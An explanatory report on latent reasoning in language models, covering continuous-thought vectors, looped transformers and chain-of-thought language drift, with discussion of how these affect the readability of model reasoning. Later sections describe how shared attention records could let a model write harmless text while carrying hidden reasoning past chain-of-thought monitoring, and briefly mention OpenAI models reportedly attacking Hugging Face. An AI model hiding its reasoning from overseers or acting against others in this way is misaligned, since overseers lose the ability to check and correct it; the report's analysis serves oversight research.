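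*THINKROUTER* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft token when the model is confident of the next word and an ordinary token when it isn't. On Qwen3-32B, this scored an average of 5.6 points more than soft tokens alone across three science and mathematics tests. The result fits poorly with the superposition account, according to which a blend should help most when several continuations are plausible. Xu and colleagues suspect that blending incompatible ideas just adds noise.

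*Latent-GRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to soft tokens and explains why this is difficult. Two successful attempts at a problem might start differently, one by multiplying and the other by dividing. With text, training can make both openings more probable, and the model still picks one of them each time. With vectors, training pulls the first soft token towards both openings at once, and their average may not lead to a solution. The method therefore trains the first soft token on only one of the successful attempts. It also adds random noise so that attempts differ, and starts from a model that has already learned by imitation to use soft tokens, because reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to use them.

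### The best results so far

Several methods from 2026 match or beat reasoning in text on competition mathematics, in models of up to 32 billion weights. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model start in continuous thoughts and then switch to written reasoning. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) alternates between the two and keeps exact calculations in text.

| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy with text, then with vectors | Tokens and vectors used |
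|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, no extra training | OLMo3-32B-Think | AIME 2025 | 60.0%, then 60.0% | 17,042, then 13,251 |
| Li and colleagues, no extra training | OLMo3-32B-Think | MATH-500 | 97.6%, then 93.6% | 4,197, then 3,427 |
| Li and colleagues, no extra training | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 70.0%, then 73.3% | 15,730, then 10,661 |
| *Latent-GRPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of four hard tests | 37.5%, then 41.7% | 5,466, then 1,649 |
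| *Selective Latent Thinking* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of four hard tests | 37.5%, then 43.4% | 5,466, then 1,546 |

Each vector takes one forward pass to produce, as a token does, so the last column is a fair guide to how much computation each model needed to answer. It doesn't include the computation used in training.

The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gains in accuracy. AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so Qwen3-14B's improvement amounts to one more correct answer. Li and colleagues also trained a version that scored 80% with a third fewer tokens, but its training data came from a stronger model, which may account for the improvement. Most of the reasoning stayed in text. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of vectors in advance, 50 to 60 worked best, out of 10,000 to 12,000 total steps.

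The two results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the best evidence for vectors, because the text baseline was also trained with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model with soft tokens scored 27.0% and its text counterpart scored 29.9%, so the advantage came entirely from that training. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak by current standards. It solved about a fifth of the AIME 2025 problems in text, while Qwen3-14B solved 70%. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on a model close to the frontier.

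### Do the vectors do the reasoning?

A higher score doesn't show that a model reasons step by step in its vectors. Several studies in 2026 removed or corrupted the vectors to check whether models do.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the vectors from pretrained models that had learned ProsQA by Coconut's method. Accuracy never fell by more than one point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. The final answer was already the most prominent category at the first vector, but in the model that wrote its reasoning, the next step was the most prominent until near the end. The Coconut models had apparently found the answer in one forward pass and then copied it from vector to vector.

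A two-layer model trained from scratch, by contrast, scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them. It also kept some weight on alternative routes, as Zhu and colleagues' account predicts. So superposition does occur, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found it only in small models trained for a single task. They attribute its absence in other models to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. In Pythia-1B, the top layers became steadily worse at preserving blends as pretraining went on.

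The vectors matter more in arithmetic. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added heavy noise to the vectors of a Llama model with a billion weights. Coconut's score on GSM8K fell from about 34% to 20%. Similar noise in the last token of a written chain of thought cut accuracy almost to zero. Some of the problems Coconut still solved are presumably easy enough for the model to answer directly, so the vectors may still have helped with the others. Cui and colleagues also found that methods which tie each vector closely to the written steps are less prone to shortcuts. But the vectors in those methods held fewer alternatives, which removes part of the reason for using vectors.

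In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues erased one vector at a time in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion weights. This changed 10% to 20% of the arithmetic answers in several of the models. An early vector often influenced a late one directly, whereas each step in written reasoning mainly influenced the next.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows most clearly how far this breaks down with longer problems. Liang and Pan gave a small CODI model a starting number and a list of others. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next one in the list, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. The vectors contained every intermediate result when there were two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two results when there were four or more.

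This could work because some steps erase what came before. If the next number is 10, then 7 and 12 both lead to 21, so it no longer matters which one the model had. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, two different results could almost never lead to the same next result, so the model had to keep track of everything. Its accuracy dropped, and the signs of step-by-step work weakened or disappeared. A written chain of thought would have recorded each result in a token or two.

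Better training can get a model to build later vectors from earlier ones. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model searching a graph needed its earlier vectors to build the last one, which contained the answer. When the researchers replaced up to eight earlier vectors with noise but restored the original last vector, accuracy stayed at 99%. But *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that the gains from continuous thoughts in a chess model came from changes to its weights during training, not from using the vectors as a scratchpad.

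### Why training takes longer

A transformer learns from text quickly because the text already contains every token. Given a 1,000-token solution, the model processes all 1,000 positions at the same time, one layer after another, in a single forward pass. It doesn't have to produce the 499th token before it can work on the 500th.

With continuous thoughts, the input at each position is the output of the previous pass. Training text can't supply it, so the passes must run one after another. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 passes in a row to train on n vectors. In a model with 100 layers, training on a written solution of 1,000 tokens takes 100 successive layer steps, because the tokens are processed in parallel, while training on 1,000 continuous thoughts takes about 100,000. The total arithmetic may be similar, but it can't be divided among the chips, so most of them would sit idle. The corrections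 to the weights also have to travel back through the whole chain, which can make training unstable. Errors jumped sharply when Hao and colleagues added three vectors per step instead of two. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* describes a failure at larger scales in which the vectors become nearly identical and training collapses.

One way to avoid the delay is to fill in all the vectors at once and refine them together. PCCoT, a relative of CODI, refines 24 vectors in three rounds. But this also shortens the chain of dependent steps from 24 to three, and a model needs extra passes mainly for long chains of dependent steps.

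The delay matters less in reinforcement learning, because a model has to produce its attempts one step at a time whether it reasons in words or vectors. In *Latent-GRPO*, the software can also record the soft tokens from each attempt and treat them as fixed inputs, so the weight update can run in parallel, as it does for text. The delay matters most in pretraining, where a model learns from trillions of tokens.

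### Should developers switch?

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues for vectors largely because text is redundant and loses detail. Pretrained models seem to make little use of the extra room in a vector, which weakens the argument about lost detail. The argument about redundancy is stronger, since the best vector methods cut the length of reasoning by more than two-thirds. But developers can also train models to write more briefly, so a proper test would compare vectors with text shortened as far as possible.

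The most practical objection is that a vast amount of human reasoning exists in text and none exists in continuous thoughts. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that a continuous space might open up many possibilities that don't help. Hao replies that Coconut would probably have done better if it had learned to reason in vectors from the start. The experiments with small models trained from scratch support him. But training a large model that way would mean giving up parallel training during pretraining, the stage that depends on it most.

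Text is also better at keeping results exact. Once a model has written 408, the number stays 408, whereas a small error in a vector can grow as the model repeatedly feeds it back. Li and colleagues warn that replacing text entirely can hurt performance on problems that need careful checking. Supporters can answer that a model can use both text and vectors, and the best results do come from mixtures. But a mixed model is cheaper to run and still writes much of its reasoning, which is a smaller gain than the theory of superposition seemed to imply.

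Finally, Hao told Quanta Magazine that companies would have to re-engineer much of what they have built around current designs. Readable reasoning also helps developers find out why a model failed and users see how it misread a request. Companies would soon switch anyway if vectors made models much more capable. So far the published gains are a few points of accuracy and shorter chains in fairly small models. Testing a large model pretrained to use continuous thoughts against a text model that cost as much to train would give much stronger evidence either way.

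## Running the same layers several times before each word

Developers can give a model more hidden computation by running some of its layers more than once before each token. The result, called a looped transformer, otherwise keeps the standard design and doesn't have to learn to read its own vectors as input. The idea dates from 2018, but several developers have recently used it in models trained on trillions of tokens. OpenAI may also have used it in GPT-6 Astra.

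### How looping works

A simple example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that the Chinese company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, each hidden state passes through 22 layers, and the result then passes through the same 22 layers again before the model produces a token. Layer 1 therefore also acts as a 23rd layer, layer 2 as a 24th, and so on up to a 44th.

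The model stores the weights of only 22 layers, but it does as much computation as a model with 44. It also needs as much memory as a 44-layer model for the attention records that are used for later tokens. The hidden state that enters layer 1 differs between the first and second runs, so the model keeps a separate record for each run.

Looping would help with the longer version of the pencil problem, where a 100-layer model had worked out by layer 90 that each class gets 133 pencils, but had too few layers left to multiply by 35 pence. If the model ran its layers twice, it would have 110 layers left for the multiplication instead of 10, and the 133 would pass from the top layer back to the bottom without being written as a token.

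But this route exists only within the computation for a single token, and the model can use it only as often as it loops. A later token can read the second-run records of earlier tokens only during its own second run. So a chain of hidden steps in Nanbeige4.2-3B can pass through at most 44 layers, however long the text is. If a model with 22 layers fed back 1,000 continuous thoughts instead, the chain could pass through about 22,000 layers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) likewise says that continuous thoughts add computation by making the sequence longer, as written reasoning does, while loops add it by running the layers again.

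Looped models are also much easier to train than models with continuous thoughts. Nothing new passes from one token to the next, so the model can still process a whole training text at once.

### The main experiments

Looped models differ in which layers they repeat and how often.

| Model | Weights | Different layers | Loops | Layers run for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 loop | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in tests | 132 with 32 loops, 260 with 64 |
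| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 3 billion, without embeddings | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion | 27 | 2 | 54 |

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model called Huginn to test how far looping could scale. Two layers process the text, the next four loop, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. Each loop receives the previous loop's result and the output of the first two layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would learn to work at different depths.

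Training Huginn took three attempts. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output and predicted text no better after 32 loops than after one. The third attempt succeeded after Geiping and colleagues changed how the layers rescale their numbers and lowered the learning rate.

The finished Huginn model solved up to 42% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with 32 loops, and none with one loop. It wrote out its steps in both cases, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. A model trained with many loops will naturally do badly with one, so Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran every layer only once. After both had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved about 10% of the problems and the twin about 2%.

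That comparison still favours Huginn, because it did many times more computation per token than its twin. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computing as training a standard model with 32 billion weights. On most general tests, however, it only roughly matched OLMo-7B, a standard model with 7 billion weights, though it was much better at mathematics. Huginn was trained on about a third as many tokens as OLMo-7B, which may partly explain why it didn't do better on the general tests.

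The number of useful loops depended on the task and on how many worked examples the model was given. Huginn's scores for choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage barely improved after eight loops. On a set of science questions, its scores stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples, and after about 32 loops with at least 25 examples. The extra loops apparently helped it use the examples.

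Huginn nevertheless did poorly on some simple sums. With 32 loops, it reliably added two numbers of four or five digits, but it rarely added four or five single digits correctly. A chain of 132 layers should be more than enough for that. A looped model's depth is therefore only an upper limit on its hidden reasoning, and the model may learn to use very little of that depth.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of models that loop through their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights matched standard models with up to 12 billion on many tests. In controlled experiments, the looped models did not store more facts than standard ones, but they were better at combining them. Raschka describes another 2025 study in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but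 improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. These results are to be expected, since looping adds computation but no new weights in which to store facts.

Ouro's results are less impressive given how much computing it uses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computing as running 10.4 billion once. A looped model of that size that matches a standard model with 12 billion weights therefore saves much memory but little computing. The 50% to 90% savings in computing power that Kahn reports are hard to reconcile with this, and may instead be savings in weights.

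Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to win a fairer comparison. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token (about 2 billion of 20 billion). It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Nanbeige4.2-3B runs through the whole stack of layers and then starts again. In a smaller version of Loopie, repeating each layer in turn worked slightly worse than repeating the whole stack at first, but better after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

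Loopie, a looped model, was trained on the same 800 billion tokens as a standard model that had 30 billion weights and used 3 billion for each token. Each training step took about the same time for both. Loopie was behind until about 600 billion tokens and ahead from then on. The looped model also did better in all four pairs of smaller models.

Loopie finished in the same time even though, by a rough measure, it did 42% more computation in its layers. It had fewer layers to keep in memory, which let the chips work on larger batches and run more efficiently. The result might be different on other hardware. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that matched computation rather than time, in models with up to 54 billion weights. SMELT estimates that running the middle half of the layers twice reduces the training computation needed for the same quality of prediction by 6.8% to 18%.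 That reduction is useful, but far too small to suggest that standard models waste most of their computation by writing tokens after a single pass.

### Why larger models have used fewer loops

Huginn trained with 32 loops on average, Ouro with four, and Loopie, the largest of these models, with two. The main reason for using few loops is the compute needed for training. Each extra loop takes about as much compute as adding the same number of new layers, and new layers also add weights. Gao and colleagues compared small models that ran their layers several times with models that had several times as many layers. The benefit of adding a loop was largest at two loops and fell quickly after that. The technical report *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) likewise found that passes beyond the second brought only marginal gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

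*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) expresses the falling return in a formula. For an ordinary model without experts, it estimates an effective size, the number of weights that a standard model would need to predict text equally well:

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

Here N is the number of weights, N_loop is the number in the looped layers, R is how many times those layers run, and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With one run, the last bracket is zero and the effective size is N. As R grows, the bracket approaches 1, so looping cannot add more than κ₁ × N_loop to the effective size. If κ₂ were 1, for example, the second run would add 63% of the possible gain, the third another 23% and the fourth another 9%.

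The formula concerns how well a model predicts ordinary text, most of which does not require long reasoning. Adding loops could keep helping for longer on multi-step problems, as Huginn's results suggest. Gao and colleagues say that more loops may be worthwhile when computing is cheap at the time the model answers, or when the model can decide how much computing to use.

Training also tends to fail when the number of loops is high. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 318 million weights. A plain looped model averaged 41.7% on five tests with three loops, 37.3% with six and 24.9% with nine. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 43 to 51 and then to more than 3,800.

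*Loop-μP* (2026) offers an explanation. Every layer adds a correction to the hidden state. In a standard model, the corrections come from different weights and point in largely unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out. A looped layer reuses the same weights, so its corrections point in similar directions. Nine equal corrections add up to nine times the size of one if they point in the same direction, compared with about three times if their directions are unrelated. *Loop-μP* therefore divides each correction by the number of loops. With this change, training remained stable with up to eight loops and 384 layers of computation.

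Fu and colleagues found another remedy, which gives every layer direct access to the previous loop's result. Their models improved from 41.5% with three loops to 43.4% with nine. Training also worked at 12 loops, but the results were worse than at nine. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 70 million to 500 million weights, where the gains shrank as loops were added and performance eventually got worse. Researchers can evidently prevent the collapse, but have not prevented the diminishing returns. All of these models are tiny, though, and nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a way to use more than two loops in mixture-of-experts models, but the largest it tested has only about 1.7 billion weights.

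Finally, loops take extra time and memory when people use the model. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop delays every token, and the standard software keeps a separate set of records for each loop. With many loops, these records may take up more memory than the model saves by storing fewer weights.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and that the technique obscures some or all of a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the decision was "potentially reckless". He noted that chains of thought had been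 one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face that July.

Pachocki was replying to this report when he put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He and other OpenAI researchers said, according to Kahn, that the company had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would remain legible. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could run at most 200 for each token, and these could be 200 different layers or 50 layers run four times.

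Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also fit a model that simply has more layers than GPT-4. Raschka thinks Astra's abilities come mainly from better training methods and data, and that any looping helped only a little.

A looped transformer runs its loops before every token, including the tokens of its chain of thought. Kahn's article instead describes it as a model whose only readable output is the final answer, and this misunderstanding caused part of the alarm. Huginn can write out its reasoning, and Ouro has a version trained to do so. A looped model might need fewer written steps because it does more work before each one, but as Raschka points out, so might a larger standard model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar scores, but Raschka doubts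 that Sol's shorter reasoning worries anyone much. On this view, looping is a small change with the same effect as making the model bigger.

For a model with a fixed number of loops, this is largely right. A 200-layer model can compute anything that a model running 50 layers four times can, because its layers could be four identical copies of those 50. In practice, the looped model is usually weaker. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) found that looping recovered only about a third of the benefit of real extra layers in models with 46 million to 110 million weights.

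Critics had a better argument about what might happen next. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also worried about a race towards deeper loops. Greenblatt said OpenAI might also have trained Astra to use many loops and be limiting the number for now. There is no public evidence that it did.

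The safety researcher Rauno Arike thinks that someone is much more likely to build a very deep looped model than an equally deep standard one, but only if large numbers of loops turn out to be practical. To make a standard model deeper, a developer has to add layers before training, use more compute throughout training, and then keep that depth. With a looped model, the developer could save compute by training with few loops and raise the number later, perhaps after a little extra training.

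Adding loops to a model after training has achieved little so far. Huginn could run with 64 loops, a number rarely used in its training, but it scored about the same on a test of conversation as it did with 32. Kolokolov's best looped model could run with twice as many loops as it had trained with, but its predictions became slightly worse. All the models that Fu and colleagues tested did best with exactly the number of loops used in their training, and one trained with nine got much worse at 12. A developer who wanted many more loops would probably have to train a model to use them. That might still be far cheaper than training a deeper model from scratch, so the critics are right that a low number of loops today is only a weak guarantee that the number will stay low. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise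 technical specifications.

More loops might also make it harder for developers to read a model's hidden states directly. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, ran Ouro with one to eight loops and asked it to judge whether answers were safe and whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. As the loops increased, Ouro's stated judgements generally became more accurate, but the accuracy of simple classifiers trained to make the same judgements from its hidden states slowly fell. Ouro was trained with only four loops, so some of the decline may come from running it with more.

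### How shared records could remove the limit

A small number of loops limits hidden reasoning only if every loop keeps its own records. Developers have two reasons to share records between loops instead. One is to save memory, since Ouro has to store records for 192 layers of computation for every token. The other is that some looped models save time by stopping early on easy tokens, so a later token that loops for longer has no records to read from the skipped loops. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a solution to both problems, in which each layer keeps only one record per token and overwrites it on every loop, so later tokens always read the most recent version.

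But this lets information from a later run on one token reach an earlier run on the next. If Nanbeige4.2-3B shared records this way, its first run on a new token would read records from its second run on the previous token. Its second run could then build on them and leave the improved result for the token after that. Each token would add up to 22 layers to the longest possible chain of hidden steps. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could pass through about 22,000 layers, as many as with 1,000 continuous thoughts, even though the model ran its layers only twice for each token.

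The model would still have to write a token each time, but the text wouldn't need to contain any of its reasoning. In principle, a model could write something harmless or irrelevant while its records carried the intermediate results. The main argument for reading chains of thought, that long reasoning has to pass through the text, would no longer hold. The model's opaque serial depth would grow with the length of its output.

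Geiping and colleagues tried a version of this on Huginn. They stored the records of only four loops at a time, so loop 5 overwrote loop 1, loop 9 overwrote loop 5, and so on up to loop 29. The first loop for each new token therefore read the record that loop 29 had stored for the previous token, so each token could add 28 loops, or 112 layers, to the chain. Huginn's score on the conversation test did not change significantly. This shows that the model could tolerate shared records without special training, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned through them.

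Some ways of sharing do not have this effect. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) describes a design that chooses how many times to loop for each token. In one version, the model keeps only the records from the first loop and rereads them in later loops, so information still moves only upwards and the limit remains.

A model would probably have to train with shared records before it could make much use of the route down. Training this way brings back the main difficulty with continuous thoughts, because the first loop for each token has to wait for the last loop of the previous token. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) trains models with shared records from scratch but avoids the full delay by using two passes, the first with ordinary attention. This kind of shortcut keeps training fast, but it doesn't directly train the model to build a chain across hundreds of tokens.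 Reinforcement learning might provide that training, since the delay matters less there.

When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing records, it halved the memory the records needed but gave consistently smaller gains, so they released the model without it. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid this drawback by letting early loops read the final loop's records without loss of quality. The goal is to save memory, so a developer could adopt such a method without intending to give the model more room for hidden reasoning.

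Looped models can also pass information between tokens more directly. Huginn normally starts its loops for each token from random numbers. When Geiping and colleagues started them from the previous token's final hidden state instead, the model needed one or two fewer loops on average to settle on a prediction. Raschka describes a related design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which mixes the previous token's final hidden state into the next input. With this design, a base model with a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. Its reasoning was not shorter after it was also trained to follow instructions.

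There is no public evidence that Astra shares records between loops or passes hidden states from one token to the next. But Pachocki did not say whether the limit on the "depth of the computation graph" applies to each token or to the whole response. Astra could meet a per-token limit and still build up long chains of hidden reasoning through shared records, which a limit on the whole response would rule out. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how Astra stores its records, without revealing how many layers or weights it has.

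## When written reasoning drifts from ordinary language

Even without loops or vectors, a model can stop reasoning in plain English by changing how it uses written tokens. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leaves it free to do this. Such training should push models away from plain language if it tightly limits their reasoning, but would not reward the change if it were no limit at all. This test is rough, because a model's wording can drift without making its answers more accurate, and a model may stay in plain English only because it never tries anything better.

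### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, say they skipped this step because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

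For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues began training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward. This reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so if the target is English, a 200-word chain with 190 English words scores 0.95. They tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well at mathematics and did slightly worse at coding.

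That small loss comes from requiring a single language, and requiring readable reasoning would cause a larger one. The reward doesn't depend on whether a sentence makes sense, so a chain of thought made of English gibberish would earn the full reward.

The comparison between the full-sized models is less controlled. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero, but R1-Zero did better on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). Freer wording may have helped R1-Zero on those two tests, but R1's training differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from the scores.

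*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mixing languages helps. It used QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages on 77% of problems posed in Chinese but on fewer than 1% of those posed in English. A related model without the same reinforcement learning switched on 9% of the Chinese problems. Blocking every English word lowered accuracy on a Chinese version of the MATH500 test by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

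Many of the switches were to English technical terms, such as "polynomial long division". The English word "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model may simply have reasoned best in whichever language it had learned a topic in, which would explain why English hindered it on the Chinese examination. Li and colleagues warn that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy.

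*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that forcing a model to reason in another widely used language typically changed its scores by only one or two points. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models on reasoning that was mostly English but kept names and key terms in Korean, and in most cases this worked better than either language alone. A bilingual person could follow all of this reasoning, so the gains don't show that models need to reason outside human language.

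### Chains of thought that people can't follow

Some chains of thought are much stranger. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by "Now final code steps". OpenAI's earlier model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

In October 2025, Arun Jose published *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 reasoning models. Jose had another AI model score how readable each chain of thought was, checking for meaningless text. Except for Anthropic's Claude models, the reasoning models often wrote illegible passages, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning,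 accuracy fell by 53%.

The strange text may not be useful shorthand, even though accuracy drops when the illegible parts are cut out. Sullivan and Koller interpret that drop as a sign that the text still means something to the model. But the cuts also remove any ordinary results in those parts, such as the 408 in the pencil problem, and leave a broken text unlike anything the model would normally continue. Either effect could lower accuracy. Jose also sampled several chains of thought for the same question and found that the less legible ones were no more likely to be right. If the strange wording were a better way to reason, one would expect them to be right more often.

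The strange words may also be left over from training. If an odd word happens to appear in several successful attempts, the model can learn to keep using it, even if it contributed nothing. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, argues that this explains o3's vocabulary better than efficiency does, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word several times in a row.

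Some informal evidence supports this view. One user added odd words that o3 often uses, such as "marinade" and "overshadow", to a request for a sudoku puzzle. The model ignored them, but when the user replaced them with other random words, its output changed and mentioned the nonsense. People who had read o3's reasoning from before its safety training thought that the repeated words probably did nothing and had mostly appeared during that later training. But one of them found even the earlier reasoning harder to read than that of any other model, including R1-Zero. The repetition may therefore be noise, while some of the other odd wording may be useful.

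The words could also be filler that only gives the model extra forward passes. This would explain why illegible text is more common on hard questions and why removing it hurts performance, though filler can't record a result such as 408. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says that a chain of thought doesn't have to be meaningful in any sense.

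Replacing each illegible passage with the same number of neutral tokens could separate these explanations. If accuracy held up, the passages were either only giving the model more computation or doing nothing, and if it collapsed, their content mattered. Jose's removal test can't distinguish these cases because it also shortens the text.

The Claude models' readable chains of thought show that a capable model can reason in plain language. They don't show whether doing so limits its performance, because Anthropic might have got better results from less readable reasoning.

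### Does better reasoning require drift?

Sullivan and Koller claim to have proved that it does. They define language drift as

LD(π) = the average over questions x of D_KL(P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here π(· | x) is the model's probability distribution over combinations of reasoning and answer for question x, and P_HL is the corresponding distribution for human writing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two distributions match and grows without limit as the model stops producing text that people do write.

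Sullivan and Koller first prove that training on worked solutions keeps drift below some fixed level, because the model must keep predicting the solutions' wording. Rewarding only the answer sets no such limit. Both results are what one would expect. Sullivan and Koller stress that a training method can permit drift without causing it.

They also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers can't both prevent drift and get the best possible performance. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people solve the pencil problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model words both its right and its wrong solutions exactly as people do. If the model is also wrong 10% of the time, its drift is zero. If it is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is about 0.14, and if it is wrong once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.60. Drift grows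 without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though every correct solution is still in ordinary English.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so its words would have changed meaning. But the model could write correct solutions of a kind that people rarely produce. For example, a randomly chosen person is very unlikely to write a plain-English proof of a hard theorem, but such a proof is still readable. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't beat people while making the same mistakes, which is a much weaker result than showing that readable reasoning reduces performance.

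Their experiments offer better evidence about when drift happens. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. For each model, they compared training on worked solutions with training that rewarded only the answer, and ran each kind five times. To measure legibility, they gave three other small models the first part of a chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess its final answer.

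For Llama and Gemma, the chains from answer-only training were harder to follow, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's chains showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift when they have to find new ways to solve a task. If so, drift would be most common on the frontier problems where reinforcement learning is most useful.

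That conclusion rests on three small models and one set of problems. Llama and Gemma still solved only 23% and 12% of the problems after answer-only training, so some of their chains may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was confused. In one example, Llama mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. If the models had developed a new and more powerful notation, they would presumably have scored better, but both solved more problems after training on ordinary worked solutions.

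Repeated runs also drifted in different directions. Llama and Gemma models from separate answer-only runs had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models trained on worked solutions did. This fits well with the drift being leftover noise, though separate runs could also settle on different codes that work equally well. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model from another run of the same training can follow a drifted chain of thought.

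### Shorter reasoning and missing steps

Developers can save computing by cutting redundant words from chains of thought. TokenSkip, a 2025 method by Heming Xia and colleagues, deletes the least important tokens from a model's chains of thought and trains the model on the shortened versions. After this training, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights used 40% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. So models can often leave out the words that make a sentence grammatical with little loss of accuracy, at least on easy problems.

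Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues that uses only prompts to compress text into a form that people can't read but models still largely understand. This is the clearest evidence for a useful shorthand, because the compressed text keeps its content, and it shows that a model doesn't need special training to use one. The method is meant to fit more text into a model's limited context, so it suggests that ordinary language limits efficiency, but it doesn't show that a model can solve new problems by using the shorthand.

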